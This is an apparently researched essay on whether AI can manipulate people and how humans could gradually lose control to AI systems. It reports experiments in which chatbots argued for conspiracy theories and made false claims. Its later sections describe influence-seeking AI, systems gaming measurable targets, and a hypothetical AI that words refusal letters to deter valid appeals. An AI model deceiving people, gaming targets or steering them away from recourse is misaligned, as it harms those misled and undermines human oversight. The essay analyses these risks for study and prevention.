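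One commenter on Lopez's essay objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that people who post on behalf of a chatbot character they believe is conscious and in danger are trying to help. The commenter called this "misguided altruism" and said that describing the behaviour without the belief would be like describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build churches. Lopez agreed that many users acted from altruism and curiosity, but replied that a relationship can harm someone who enters it willingly, and that the characters had also made users feel more important than they were. Other commenters suspected that the users had already felt this way.

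Altruism better explains why someone would do so much unpaid work, and this explanation could be tested. If it is right, users who stop believing that their chatbot is conscious should mostly stop campaigning for it. If they carry on, the attention or friendships they found in the movement may matter more. Even with good motives, a person who neglects their family to rescue a being that doesn't exist is acting against their own interests.

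### The argument that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks fears of mass manipulation are greatly exaggerated. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that if people had evolved to believe whatever they heard, others would have exploited them until listening no longer benefited them. He infers that people must have evolved ways to check what they are told. They compare a claim with what they already believe, consider the arguments for it, and judge whether the speaker is competent and well-intentioned. When these checks are inconclusive, people mostly keep their old view. Mercier concludes that they are more likely to reject something true than to accept something false.

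Governments and parties have spent enormous sums on persuasion, usually with disappointing results. Studies of Nazi propaganda suggest that it worked best where antisemitism was already strong, and that radio propaganda could backfire where antisemitism was weak. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns and estimated that contacting voters in general elections had, on average, no persuasive effect.

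Mercier also argues that people hold many false beliefs without acting on them. In 2016, conspiracy theorists claimed that criminals were abusing children in a Washington pizzeria. Many Americans told pollsters that this might be true, but hardly any behaved as though children were in danger. Some left the restaurant bad reviews, and one man arrived with a rifle. The philosopher Dan Williams adds that much misinformation meets a demand. People reward whoever gives them reasons for a conclusion they already want to reach, so their hostility or distrust may be more a cause of the false claim than a result of it.

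The vaccine cases mostly fit this argument. Filipinos had recently lived through a real vaccine scare and had their own reasons to distrust China. Samoan parents had heard about two real deaths. Even the American Facebook users who read about a death after vaccination were responding to an accurate news report, which is roughly what a careful reader should do.

Even careful readers can come to harm. Checking that a story about a vaccine injury is true and comes from a reliable source doesn't reveal how many uneventful vaccinations went unreported. Reasonable distrust can also spread too far, as it did when worries about one dengue vaccine led Filipino parents to refuse measles vaccine. A manipulator can therefore mislead people who aren't gullible by finding a real grievance and repeatedly drawing attention to it.

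Spiral personas are harder to explain as the product of existing wants, because few people could have wanted to campaign for a chatbot before they had used one. Mercier could reply that Lopez found many of the users were already interested in mysticism, and that such cases may be very rare. Lopez put ChatGPT's audience in 2025 at 190 million people a day, so even 10,000 cases would be only about one in 19,000 users. That would be consistent with Mercier's claim about most people, but a movement can do damage with far fewer than 10,000 members.

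Supporters of the campaign to keep GPT-4o were defending something they valued, as Mercier would expect, but they had come to value it through months of use. The argument that messages succeed only when they fit existing wants barely applies to a service that gradually gives people new ones. Friendships and hobbies also create new wants, so this alone isn't manipulation. But a company, or conceivably an AI system, could gain committed supporters this way without winning an argument.

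Explaining a message's success by people's supposed existing wants or fears also risks circular reasoning, because almost any successful message can be matched to one afterwards. A fair test would measure people's distrust first, then randomly assign some of them to receive a message and see whether it changed the behaviour of those who had started out trusting. A health service could do this safely with an accurate message in favour of vaccination, and check vaccination records instead of asking people what they intend to do.

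## Whether being manipulated once makes people easier to manipulate again

Filipino parents who refused the measles vaccine had already lived through a scare about a dengue vaccine. This doesn't show that the first scare lowered their resistance to the next, because people who believe one false story may already have been prone to believing others.

Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 each have a 50% chance of falling for any given trick, and the other 900 each have a 5% chance. The first trick fools 95 people. A second, unrelated trick then fools about 29% of those 95, compared with 7.5% of everyone else. Earlier victims are nearly four times as likely to fall for the second trick, even though the first one didn't make anyone more susceptible.

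To find out whether manipulation lowers resistance to later manipulation, researchers would have to choose at random who gets manipulated first. Half the participants might talk with a chatbot that misleads them about something harmless, such as the history of a board game, while the other half have an honest conversation. A month later, everyone would hear a misleading argument and a sound one on a new subject, from a different source. If the misleading argument persuaded the first group more than the second, the earlier manipulation had made them easier to mislead. If both arguments persuaded the first group less, it had made them more distrustful. If the groups responded alike, the people who were easily misled had probably been that way before the experiment.

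The researchers would also need to reveal the first deception early to a random half of those deceived, because finding out might change people more than the deception did. Existing studies test only parts of this design.

### Repeated statements feel truer

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements and later rate the truth of a second list that mixes old statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, it estimated that repetition raises perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations (SD). The estimate was 0.17 SD for headlines,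 and 0.25 SD when the test came more than a week later. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people saw trivia statements up to 27 times, and perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

A common explanation for why repetition makes statements seem true is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Knowing the subject gives little protection, though repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements seem true.

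The first encounter seems to matter most. Repetition made statements seem truer by only 0.10 SD when people had to judge whether they were true on first seeing them, compared with 0.47 SD when people just read or heard them. If the first encounter came with a sign that the statement was false, such as an unreliable source or a correction, people on average found the repeated statement less true than a new one. A plain "false" label had no reliable effect, but that result rests on only five estimates.

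Repeating a claim helps a manipulator get people to believe it, but it also helps someone who is telling the truth. These studies don't show that repetition makes people readier to believe a different claim, so it may not lower their resistance to manipulation.

### Distrust of sources and of genuine evidence

Manipulation could do broader damage by making people distrust the sources that would correct them. Suppose a woman thinks a false rumour is 80% likely to be true (odds of 4 to 1), and a health agency denies it. If she believes the agency is nine times as likely to deny a false rumour as a true one, the denial should lower her estimate to about 31%. If she believes it is only one and a half times as likely, her estimate should fall only to about 73%. Her distrust of the agency can therefore keep her believing the rumour even if she reasons correctly.

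The best evidence on this kind of distrust comes from efforts to fight misinformation. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news about misinformation. Participants then rated two false statements and three true ones on a four-point scale.

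In the United States, five of the six kinds of post lowered ratings of the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. Four of the six also lowered ratings of the true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. The pattern in Poland was similar, but the posts had no significant effects in Hong Kong. Trust in institutions such as journalism and science mostly stayed the same. All the effects had disappeared in an American follow-up a week later.

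Merely hearing about misinformation can therefore make people briefly doubt true statements. But two posts are very little exposure, and years of accusations that everyone is lying might have a more lasting effect.

Knowing that convincing fakes exist also gives people a reason to dismiss genuine evidence. A politician caught on a real recording can call it a deepfake, and the more fakes the public has seen, the more plausible the excuse sounds. People will dismiss real accounts on weak evidence, as when posts on X wrongly took the strikes on Yandex as proof that many political accounts were Russian bots. But those posts don't show whether earlier encounters with actual bots made anyone quicker to do so.

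Hoes and colleagues provide only indirect evidence here, because nobody in their experiment was trying to deny a true statement. A better test would warn a random half of participants about deepfakes, then show some participants a genuine recording and others a fake one, with the same denial from the person in it. If the warning made people accept both denials more often, it would have helped liars as well as victims of fakes.

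Restoring trust also requires something reliable to trust. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments on conspiracy theories that were still new, about Charlie Kirk's assassination and the first attempt on Donald Trump's life. Talking with an AI that argued against the theories increased trust in the official explanation of Kirk's death. It didn't increase trust in the Trump case, perhaps because there was no clear official explanation at the time.

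### Reliance on one adviser

Someone who gets good advice from one source for months may stop checking it, which would help whoever later gained control of that source. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes people who judged true and fake content over several weeks and were 21 percentage points more accurate with an AI's help. By the fourth week, their accuracy without the AI immediately after a session had fallen by 15.3 points, mainly because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy without the AI before a session had not changed significantly.

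The results look more like a temporary drop in vigilance after using the AI than a loss of skill, which should have lowered both unaided scores. Some participants may also have been tired. Even a temporary drop could matter for someone who uses a chatbot all day.

Trust might build up in a similar way. Participants' trust in the chatbot service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during four weeks of ordinary use, before the covert arguments about basic income began. Velez and colleagues later found that these arguments had an effect of 0.060 SD among people who trusted the service and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

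In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whichever side the chatbot argued, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. So using AI often doesn't necessarily make people easier to persuade, and some users may learn what to doubt. Neither comparison shows causation, since people chose how much to use AI.

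### Conversations that lower or raise conspiracy belief

Researchers first used such conversations to reduce conspiracy belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced conspiracy belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to a review cited by Velez and colleagues.

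*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why this works by removing possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The effect survived when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or halved the length of the AI's replies. A single tailored message worked too. The only change that substantially weakened the effect was telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

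Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether facts help only the side that is right. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. In most of the experiments, they allowed the AI to lie. In the first three experiments, GPT-4o moved belief by similar amounts in both directions unless the researchers told it to use only accurate information. A fourth experiment tested newer models with their usual safeguards.

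| Model | Rise when arguing for the theory (points out of 100) | Fall when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

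OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points.

The effects of arguing for and against a theory are more fairly compared in points than in SDs, and in points neither side has a consistent advantage. Everyone in this study started out uncertain, so their answers varied little and an ordinary change in points produced a large figure in SDs. That is why the rise of 13.6 points equals 1.19 SD, far more than the average reduction of 0.45 SD. Arguing against a theory did produce more big changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

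Accuracy limited the AI's influence less than one might hope. Claude raised belief more than Gemini while making far fewer false claims. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information reduced the rise in belief by about two thirds, partly because the AI failed to promote the theory in 15% of conversations, often arguing against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context.

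The experiments also provide some evidence about later resistance. When the AI argued for one theory, it also increased people's belief in other theories that the conversation never mentioned, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance. Misleading people didn't reduce their trust in AI, which rose by 0.33 SD after the AI promoted a theory and 0.23 SD after it argued against one. Across all four experiments, the gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was 5.4 points wider for each additional SD of trust. If trust caused that difference, a rise of 0.33 SD would widen the gap by only about 2 points, compared with a gap of about 26 points in the first experiment.

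Participants were still open to correction. After the first experiment, those whom the AI had misled had a second conversation, in which they learned of the deception and heard its false claims rebutted. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. However, belief ended 12.1 points below its starting level among people who had heard only the case against a theory, so the correction may have left about 6 points of the false case's effect in place. The gap could also be due to differences between the corrective conversation and the ordinary case against the theory.

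Because the researchers corrected people immediately, nobody knows how long the raised belief would have lasted. On policy questions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of AI's effect had faded after a typical gap of ten months. A real manipulator wouldn't admit the deception, and a correction that came weeks later from a distrusted source would probably work less well.

The new beliefs also had less effect on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts and rated how likely they would be to share them. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, that proportion rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may hesitate to publicly support a theory they have only just come to find plausible,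 which would slow the spread of a false belief.

### Weaker confidence in political views

A manipulator might succeed just by making people less sure of what they already believe. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked with GPT-4 about subjects such as housing or immigration. The researchers told the AI to strengthen people's views, weaken them or talk about something non-political. It reduced people's confidence in their views but showed no sign of increasing it, and the reduction lasted up to 21 days. Sevi and Mekik's *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, which appears to describe the same experiment, puts the average loss of confidence at about 4 percentage points.

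This may partly reflect how confident people were at the start. Someone who is already 90% confident can't become much more confident, whereas people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory could move a long way in either direction. The results therefore don't show that AI can only weaken beliefs.

Lower confidence in a belief makes people more responsive to the next argument against it. An argument that should divide the odds of a belief by three would lower a 95% belief by about 9 points, to 86%, but a 91% belief by about 14 points, to 77%. This is only a rough guide, because a survey rating of confidence isn't exactly a probability. The arithmetic is the same whether the argument is sound or misleading.

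Losing confidence helps someone who was too sure of a mistake and next hears better evidence, but it harms someone who was right and next hears a skilled liar. The experiments so far don't show which is more common, because they end before anyone tries to persuade the participants again. Researchers could test this by weakening people's confidence, then giving some of them a sound argument and others a misleading one. If the first group changed their views much more, that would suggest the lost confidence reflected openness to evidence.

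Doubt can also help a manipulator directly, because people who no longer feel sure may stop arguing, voting or protesting. That would fit the weaker claim about manipulation, which requires only that people become confused. But a 4-point fall in confidence on a survey is poor evidence that people will stop voting.

### Warnings and training

A simple defence is to warn people in advance. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this by showing some participants a short notice saying that people can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the notice reduced the change in political views by 48% (37% to 60%), or about 2 points out of 100. It didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

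The warning may have helped people resist misleading arguments, or it may have made them ignore good ones as well. Orchinik and Rand tested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their results can't show which happened. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not make their false conspiracy beliefs harder to change. This is mildly encouraging, but that notice didn't mention selective information, and people may treat factual beliefs differently from political opinions.

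*Inoculation*, also called prebunking, gives people practice at recognising manipulation techniques through games, videos or short texts. Researchers have disagreed about whether it helps people tell true from false. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes two studies which found that it only made people call more items false, including true ones. Supporters of the method responded by reanalysing 33 of their own experiments, with 37,025 people. Their paper, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), found that games and videos did improve people's ability to tell true from false.

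*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a review of 42 studies, found that inoculation led people to rate misinformation as less credible (by 0.36 standard deviations) and real information as more credible (by 0.20). Inoculation had no clear effect on willingness to share misinformation.

People who recognise a manipulation technique can still misjudge a claim, because true claims can be emotional too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation improved judgements of truth only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, found something similar when Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, rated claims. Teaching it common persuasion strategies made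 it rate true claims as more doubtful and worsened its judgement. Adding a reminder that persuasion doesn't prove falsehood reversed both effects.

Guo and colleagues also taught the strategies to people in an experiment with 749 Americans. The lesson with the reminder widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which could be due to chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points (0.03 to 0.80) on unfamiliar claims but barely changed on familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed the same, so the training didn't make people more cynical.

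Advice on checking sources did worse in the experiments by Hoes and colleagues. Tips on spotting biased news, which included looking for several sources and perspectives, made Americans more doubtful of true statements but not of false ones. This was a weak test of training, because participants only read the tips in two posts. A better test would have participants practise checking sources, then assess them weeks later.

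Even training that improves judgement can cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose 95 of every 100 stories a man reads are true, and he believes 80% of the true stories and 40% of the false ones. Training lowers these figures to 76% and 20%. The gap between them, which is the usual measure of success, widens from 40 to 56 points. But for each additional false story he rejects, he also rejects almost four more true ones. The training may still be worthwhile if the false stories are dangerous, such as those promising to double his savings.

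In many trials, participants also see far more false claims than they normally would. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* suggests that this may itself cause some of the scepticism researchers observe. It also notes that people must opt in to prebunking and that field studies are scarce. In one field study on YouTube, videos improved recognition of manipulation techniques, but none of the field studies measured behaviour such as sharing.

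The benefits of training also fade. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* describes five experiments with 11,759 people, in which reminder sessions helped the effects last. Repeating the training for a whole population would take a lot of work, and the people who most need it might be the least likely to sign up.

Instructing the AI to use only accurate information weakened its arguments for conspiracy theories without making its arguments against them significantly less effective. Nobody has yet shown that a warning can do this. But only whoever runs the model can add the instruction, so it doesn't protect people when that person is the manipulator.

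## How humans could lose control slowly without noticing

In the best-known stories of AI takeover, a system seeking power hides its aims until it is strong enough to win. People would notice that kind of takeover when it happened, even if they could no longer stop it. A slow loss of control might have no such moment. People would still vote, own companies and give orders, but doing so would gradually have less effect.

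There are three slow routes to this outcome, and they could all operate at once.

| Route | How people lose influence | Needs an AI that seeks power? | Needs manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by AI | AI systems overpower or outmanoeuvre people | Yes | No, though it would help |
| Institutions stop needing people | AI does the work that gave people bargaining power | No | No |
| Targets drift from human aims | AI systems raise profits or ratings in ways people wouldn't want | No | No, but it tends to produce manipulation |
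| Persuasion changes people's values | People come to accept having less influence | No | Usually, though open persuasion could also do it |

### Christiano's two kinds of failure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is an early account of a slow loss of control. It starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are quick to measure. A campaign that wants a man's vote can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping him decide whether the candidate would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the advice helped. Machine learning widens the gap between these two tasks by testing vastly more options against the measurable goal.

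Reported crime is one of his examples. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year, and victims report 800 of them. Better policing prevents 100 burglaries, so reports fall to 720. A confusing new reporting form prevents none, but it deters a quarter of the victims who would have reported, so reports fall to 600. A system that tries both and keeps whichever lowers the reported figure more will keep the form.

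Christiano expects people to fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures, but he expects that as the systems become more complicated, people will have to automate the fixing too and give it its own measurable target. In his story, companies end up making much of their profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors try to use their wealth to improve the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

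Small versions of this problem already exist. Twitter ranked posts to increase engagement, and people saw angrier political posts, which they valued less. The methods that made chatbots better at changing opinions also tended to make them less accurate. In both cases, researchers detected the problem using fairly simple measurements. These cases support Christiano's claim that the targets given to systems drift from what people want, but not his further claim that people will become unable to correct those targets.

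Christiano's other kind of failure does involve AI that seeks influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, so it could keep a system that performs well in order to gain influence. Such systems might be useful for years, until a war or cyberattack made so many automated systems fail at once that people couldn't recover. He also imagines a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and find that it has no effect. He thought influence-seeking AI was plausible but didn't know how common it would be.

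### Why institutions might stop serving people

Christiano was describing what might happen if people failed to make AI do what they intend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence even if AI systems never coordinate to seek power. It makes six claims, which a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, summarises roughly as follows.

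1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve human interests fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems rely on human work and thinking.
3. Systems that rely more on AI and less on people will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may outcompete people partly by pursuing an institution's goals more ruthlessly, which would widen the gap between those goals and human interests.
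5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow, because economic power buys political influence, for example.
6. People could therefore lose their influence for good, and in the extreme case die out.

The argument depends most on the idea that institutions serve people because they need them. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Because people can strike, emigrate or refuse orders, they have some influence even where they have no vote. If machines did all this work, elections and legal rights could continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring them.

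Oil states offer a rough comparison. A government funded by oil depends less on its taxpayers, and many such governments are autocratic. But Norway has remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when it found oil. This suggests that representation can survive even when a government doesn't depend economically on its citizens, at least where representation was established first. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, though, so they don't show what would happen if a state no longer needed them.

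### The economy, culture and the state

Companies first use AI because it does some tasks more cheaply, and their competitors copy them. As AI takes over more of the work, wages make up less of the economy, and people rely more on investments or government payments. People with neither have little money to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want. Companies may also let AI decide what to buy and build, because waiting for a person's approval would slow them down.

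People could get richer while losing control. Suppose they direct all the spending in an economy worth 100 units. The economy then grows to 1,000 units, of which people direct 300 and AI systems direct 700 for companies that nobody closely supervises. People have three times as much to spend, but they now direct only 30% of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people would also struggle to afford necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy.

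Culture has always needed people to create it and pass it on, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to disappear with them. If AI wrote most of the songs, news and arguments, and also kept people company, a harmful belief could keep spreading even as its believers stopped working or having children. AI could also produce new variants of an idea much faster than people could learn which ones harmed them.

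In government, officials might first ask AI which laws to pass, then have it draft them, and later rely on it to explain what the law is. If police and soldiers were automated, there would be no humans in those roles who could refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have little financial reason to represent its citizens.

A change in one area would make changes in the others harder to resist. Suppose voters want a law that reserves some jobs for people. Companies that profit from automation spend some of those profits opposing the law. The AI-written news that voters follow describes the reserved jobs as wasteful, and the treasury warns that the law would reduce its revenue. The law fails and companies automate more, which leaves the law's supporters with less money and influence for their next attempt.

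The same links could help people recover. Voters who still had power could tax the companies and pay for independent news, which would make the next reform easier. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think these systems will affect one another, but weaker reasons to think the harmful cycle will outweigh the helpful one. The outcome probably depends on how early people act.

### Whether people would notice and stop it

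Economic growth could hide the loss of control, because people who are getting richer have less reason to ask who makes the decisions. In Christiano's account, the systems aim to make society appear prosperous, since prosperity is easy to measure. Most people may never agree that something has gone wrong.

Each step toward relying on AI also benefits whoever takes it. In a story from 80,000 Hours, a financial firm's AI outperforms human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. Later, a company's directors overrule their AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. Those who hold back lose customers or elections to rivals who use AI. Christiano expects a country that slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily.

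Competition explains a gradual loss of control better than ignorance does, because many people have already noticed the problem. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who didn't want humanity to live permanently under an AI's rule but saw no alternative once AI far surpasses human intelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). People could then see that something had changed without knowing what to ask for.

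Countries have sometimes agreed to limit a technology, as they did when they phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But companies had substitutes for those chemicals, and a country that kept using them gained no military advantage. An agreement to limit AI would be harder to reach and enforce.

### Where manipulation enters the argument

Much of this argument doesn't depend on manipulation. A company can replace its accountants with software without deceiving them. A state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes has less reason to please them, even if they all know this. But manipulation could contribute at several points.

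- Systems that aim at profit may find that misleading customers pays.
- Companies may use some of their profits to turn public opinion against regulation.
- Governments may use AI to influence citizens in ways that make it harder for them to organise.
- Persuasive systems may change what people value, so that they no longer mind losing influence.

Misleading customers or dividing protesters would speed up a process that could happen anyway. A change in values would do more, because it would remove people's reason to resist. It would also resemble the world Kokotajlo imagined, where AI tools entrench an ideology without any AI planning it.

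The persuasion experiments provide little evidence that AI can change values this way. Most of the effect of a conversation with AI had faded after about ten months, and eight weeks of covert argument barely changed opinions. But the experiments tested adults who had already formed their values, and most used only a single conversation. A child who grows up with an AI companion may have no earlier view for it to overcome, and the companion can renew its influence every day. Nobody has tested this, and a full test would take decades.

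Even if values changed, it would be hard to tell whether manipulation was the cause. Suppose the share of people who think it matters that humans run the government falls from 80% to 40% over thirty years. Those who changed their minds may have seen AI run hospitals well and reasonably concluded that it could govern too. Or companies may have trained chatbots to keep users content, and the chatbots may have learned to change the subject whenever politics upset someone. A survey would show the same fall in both cases.

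Neither case would look harmful if judged by people's present aims. A better test is whether they would still accept the change after learning how it happened, although thirty years of influence could shape that answer too.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, offers a reason for optimism, which is that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly, so others would copy those who were flourishing. This seems plausible for a harm like addiction, which friends and family can see, but less so for a loss of political influence, because someone who has lost it can be as healthy and rich as their neighbours.

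### What critics dispute

Some critics doubt that AI will replace people as thoroughly as the argument requires. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue without interruption. If investment dried up, or if damage to institutions disrupted the AI industry, the process might stop while the economy still needed people. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that even an AI with the full range of human abilities wouldn't make a "post-human bureaucracy" possible.

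In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says that people who had expected AI to sideline humans would have predicted far more unemployment from today's systems than has occurred. This is good evidence that displacement can lag well behind what AI can do, but weaker evidence that displacement won't happen. Ball admits that his view could prove wrong if companies run by AI begin to beat those run by people. The argument that humans could slowly lose control also doesn't require AI to replace everyone, only that institutions could carry on without the people who might refuse to cooperate.

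Davidson mainly objects that someone would still own the machines. People who lost their wages could keep their shares and have AI invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. He expects this to concentrate power in a few people rather than take it from everyone. He guesses that everyone losing power despite reliably aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

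One reply is that people can own something without controlling it. Britain's tax office collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. But English kings didn't lose their power quietly. One was executed after a civil war and another was deposed in a revolution, so the example is poor evidence that owners would lose control without a fight.

Another reply is that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can rebuild them from her wages, but someone who lives off investments and cannot sell their labor has no such option. Even if Davidson is right that a few dozen owners and officials would stay in charge, everyone else would have lost their influence.

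Davidson also expects leaders to have truthful AI advisers that would warn them before they lost power. Leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement, and a gradual problem would give them time. But a leader who believed the warning would still have to negotiate with rivals over what each side gives up, and some might accept losing control later in exchange for decades of wealth and power. A government's AI might also serve the institution rather than the minister who consults it. The public's advisers are products that someone else runs, and Davidson describes a possible scenario in which most people prefer AI systems that play down the danger.

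He also doubts that AI would remain slightly misaligned for long, because many AI systems would be working on alignment. They should either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would be the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. This argument is persuasive if alignment means serving humanity. But if it means doing what the developer or owner wants, an AI could be perfectly aligned with a company whose aims conflict with the public's.

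### Delegation and loss of control

Davidson thinks that failing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. 80,000 Hours distinguishes between humanity choosing to let AI run things and giving up control unintentionally. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. Similarly, airline passengers choose a destination but leave the flying to the pilot.

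Handing a decision to AI can reasonably count as delegation if people chose to do it, can tell whether the results are what they wanted, and can take the decision back. When they can no longer take it back, they have lost control of it, even if the results are still good.

In November 2026, AI company leaders disagreed publicly about how much authority people should hand to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. It also cited the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn over "life-critical" decisions to AI, but that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads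 Meta's AI work, rejected any "handover" of society to AI. Castro reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible".

Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern society but sees benefits in letting it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's reply didn't address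 his earlier remarks.

Amodei, Wang and Altman all say they oppose letting AI govern, so their public positions are closer than the argument suggests. But Ball says there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over running institutions, and that people hold this view because they think the takeover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted to replace people with machines. If Ball is right about the industry, this could happen in full view without anyone really choosing it.

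Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear for a car but less clear for a government, because governing consists largely of tasks. A state could automate its tax assessments, permits and benefits one at a time without deciding to let AI govern.

### A benefits agency

Imagine an agency that decides 200,000 disability claims a year. It has 400 caseworkers, who spend three hours on each claim.

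1. An AI reads each file and recommends a decision. A caseworker checks the file and decides.
2. Caseworkers agree with 97% of the recommendations, so managers cut the time per claim to 20 minutes. Caseworkers still sign every decision but no longer read most of the files.
3. The AI approves clear cases automatically. Claimants wait days instead of months, and few of them complain about an approval.
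4. The AI also refuses claims, and people decide only the appeals. The agency cuts its caseworkers from 400 to 40.
5. A second AI takes over the appeals. Parliament adopts rules so detailed that only software can apply them, and the agency dismisses its last caseworkers.
6. Hospitals and banks connect their own systems to the agency's decisions and stop assessing people themselves.

Manipulation could help the agency get from step 4 to step 5. Because appeals are expensive, managers tell the AI that writes refusal letters to reduce appeals. Without seeking power or writing anything false, the AI tries many wordings and finds that a sympathetic letter saying most appeals fail cuts the share of refused claimants who appeal from 10% to 4%. Some people with good cases give up. Managers take the fall in appeals as a sign that the decisions have improved, and use it to argue that human reviewers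 are no longer necessary.

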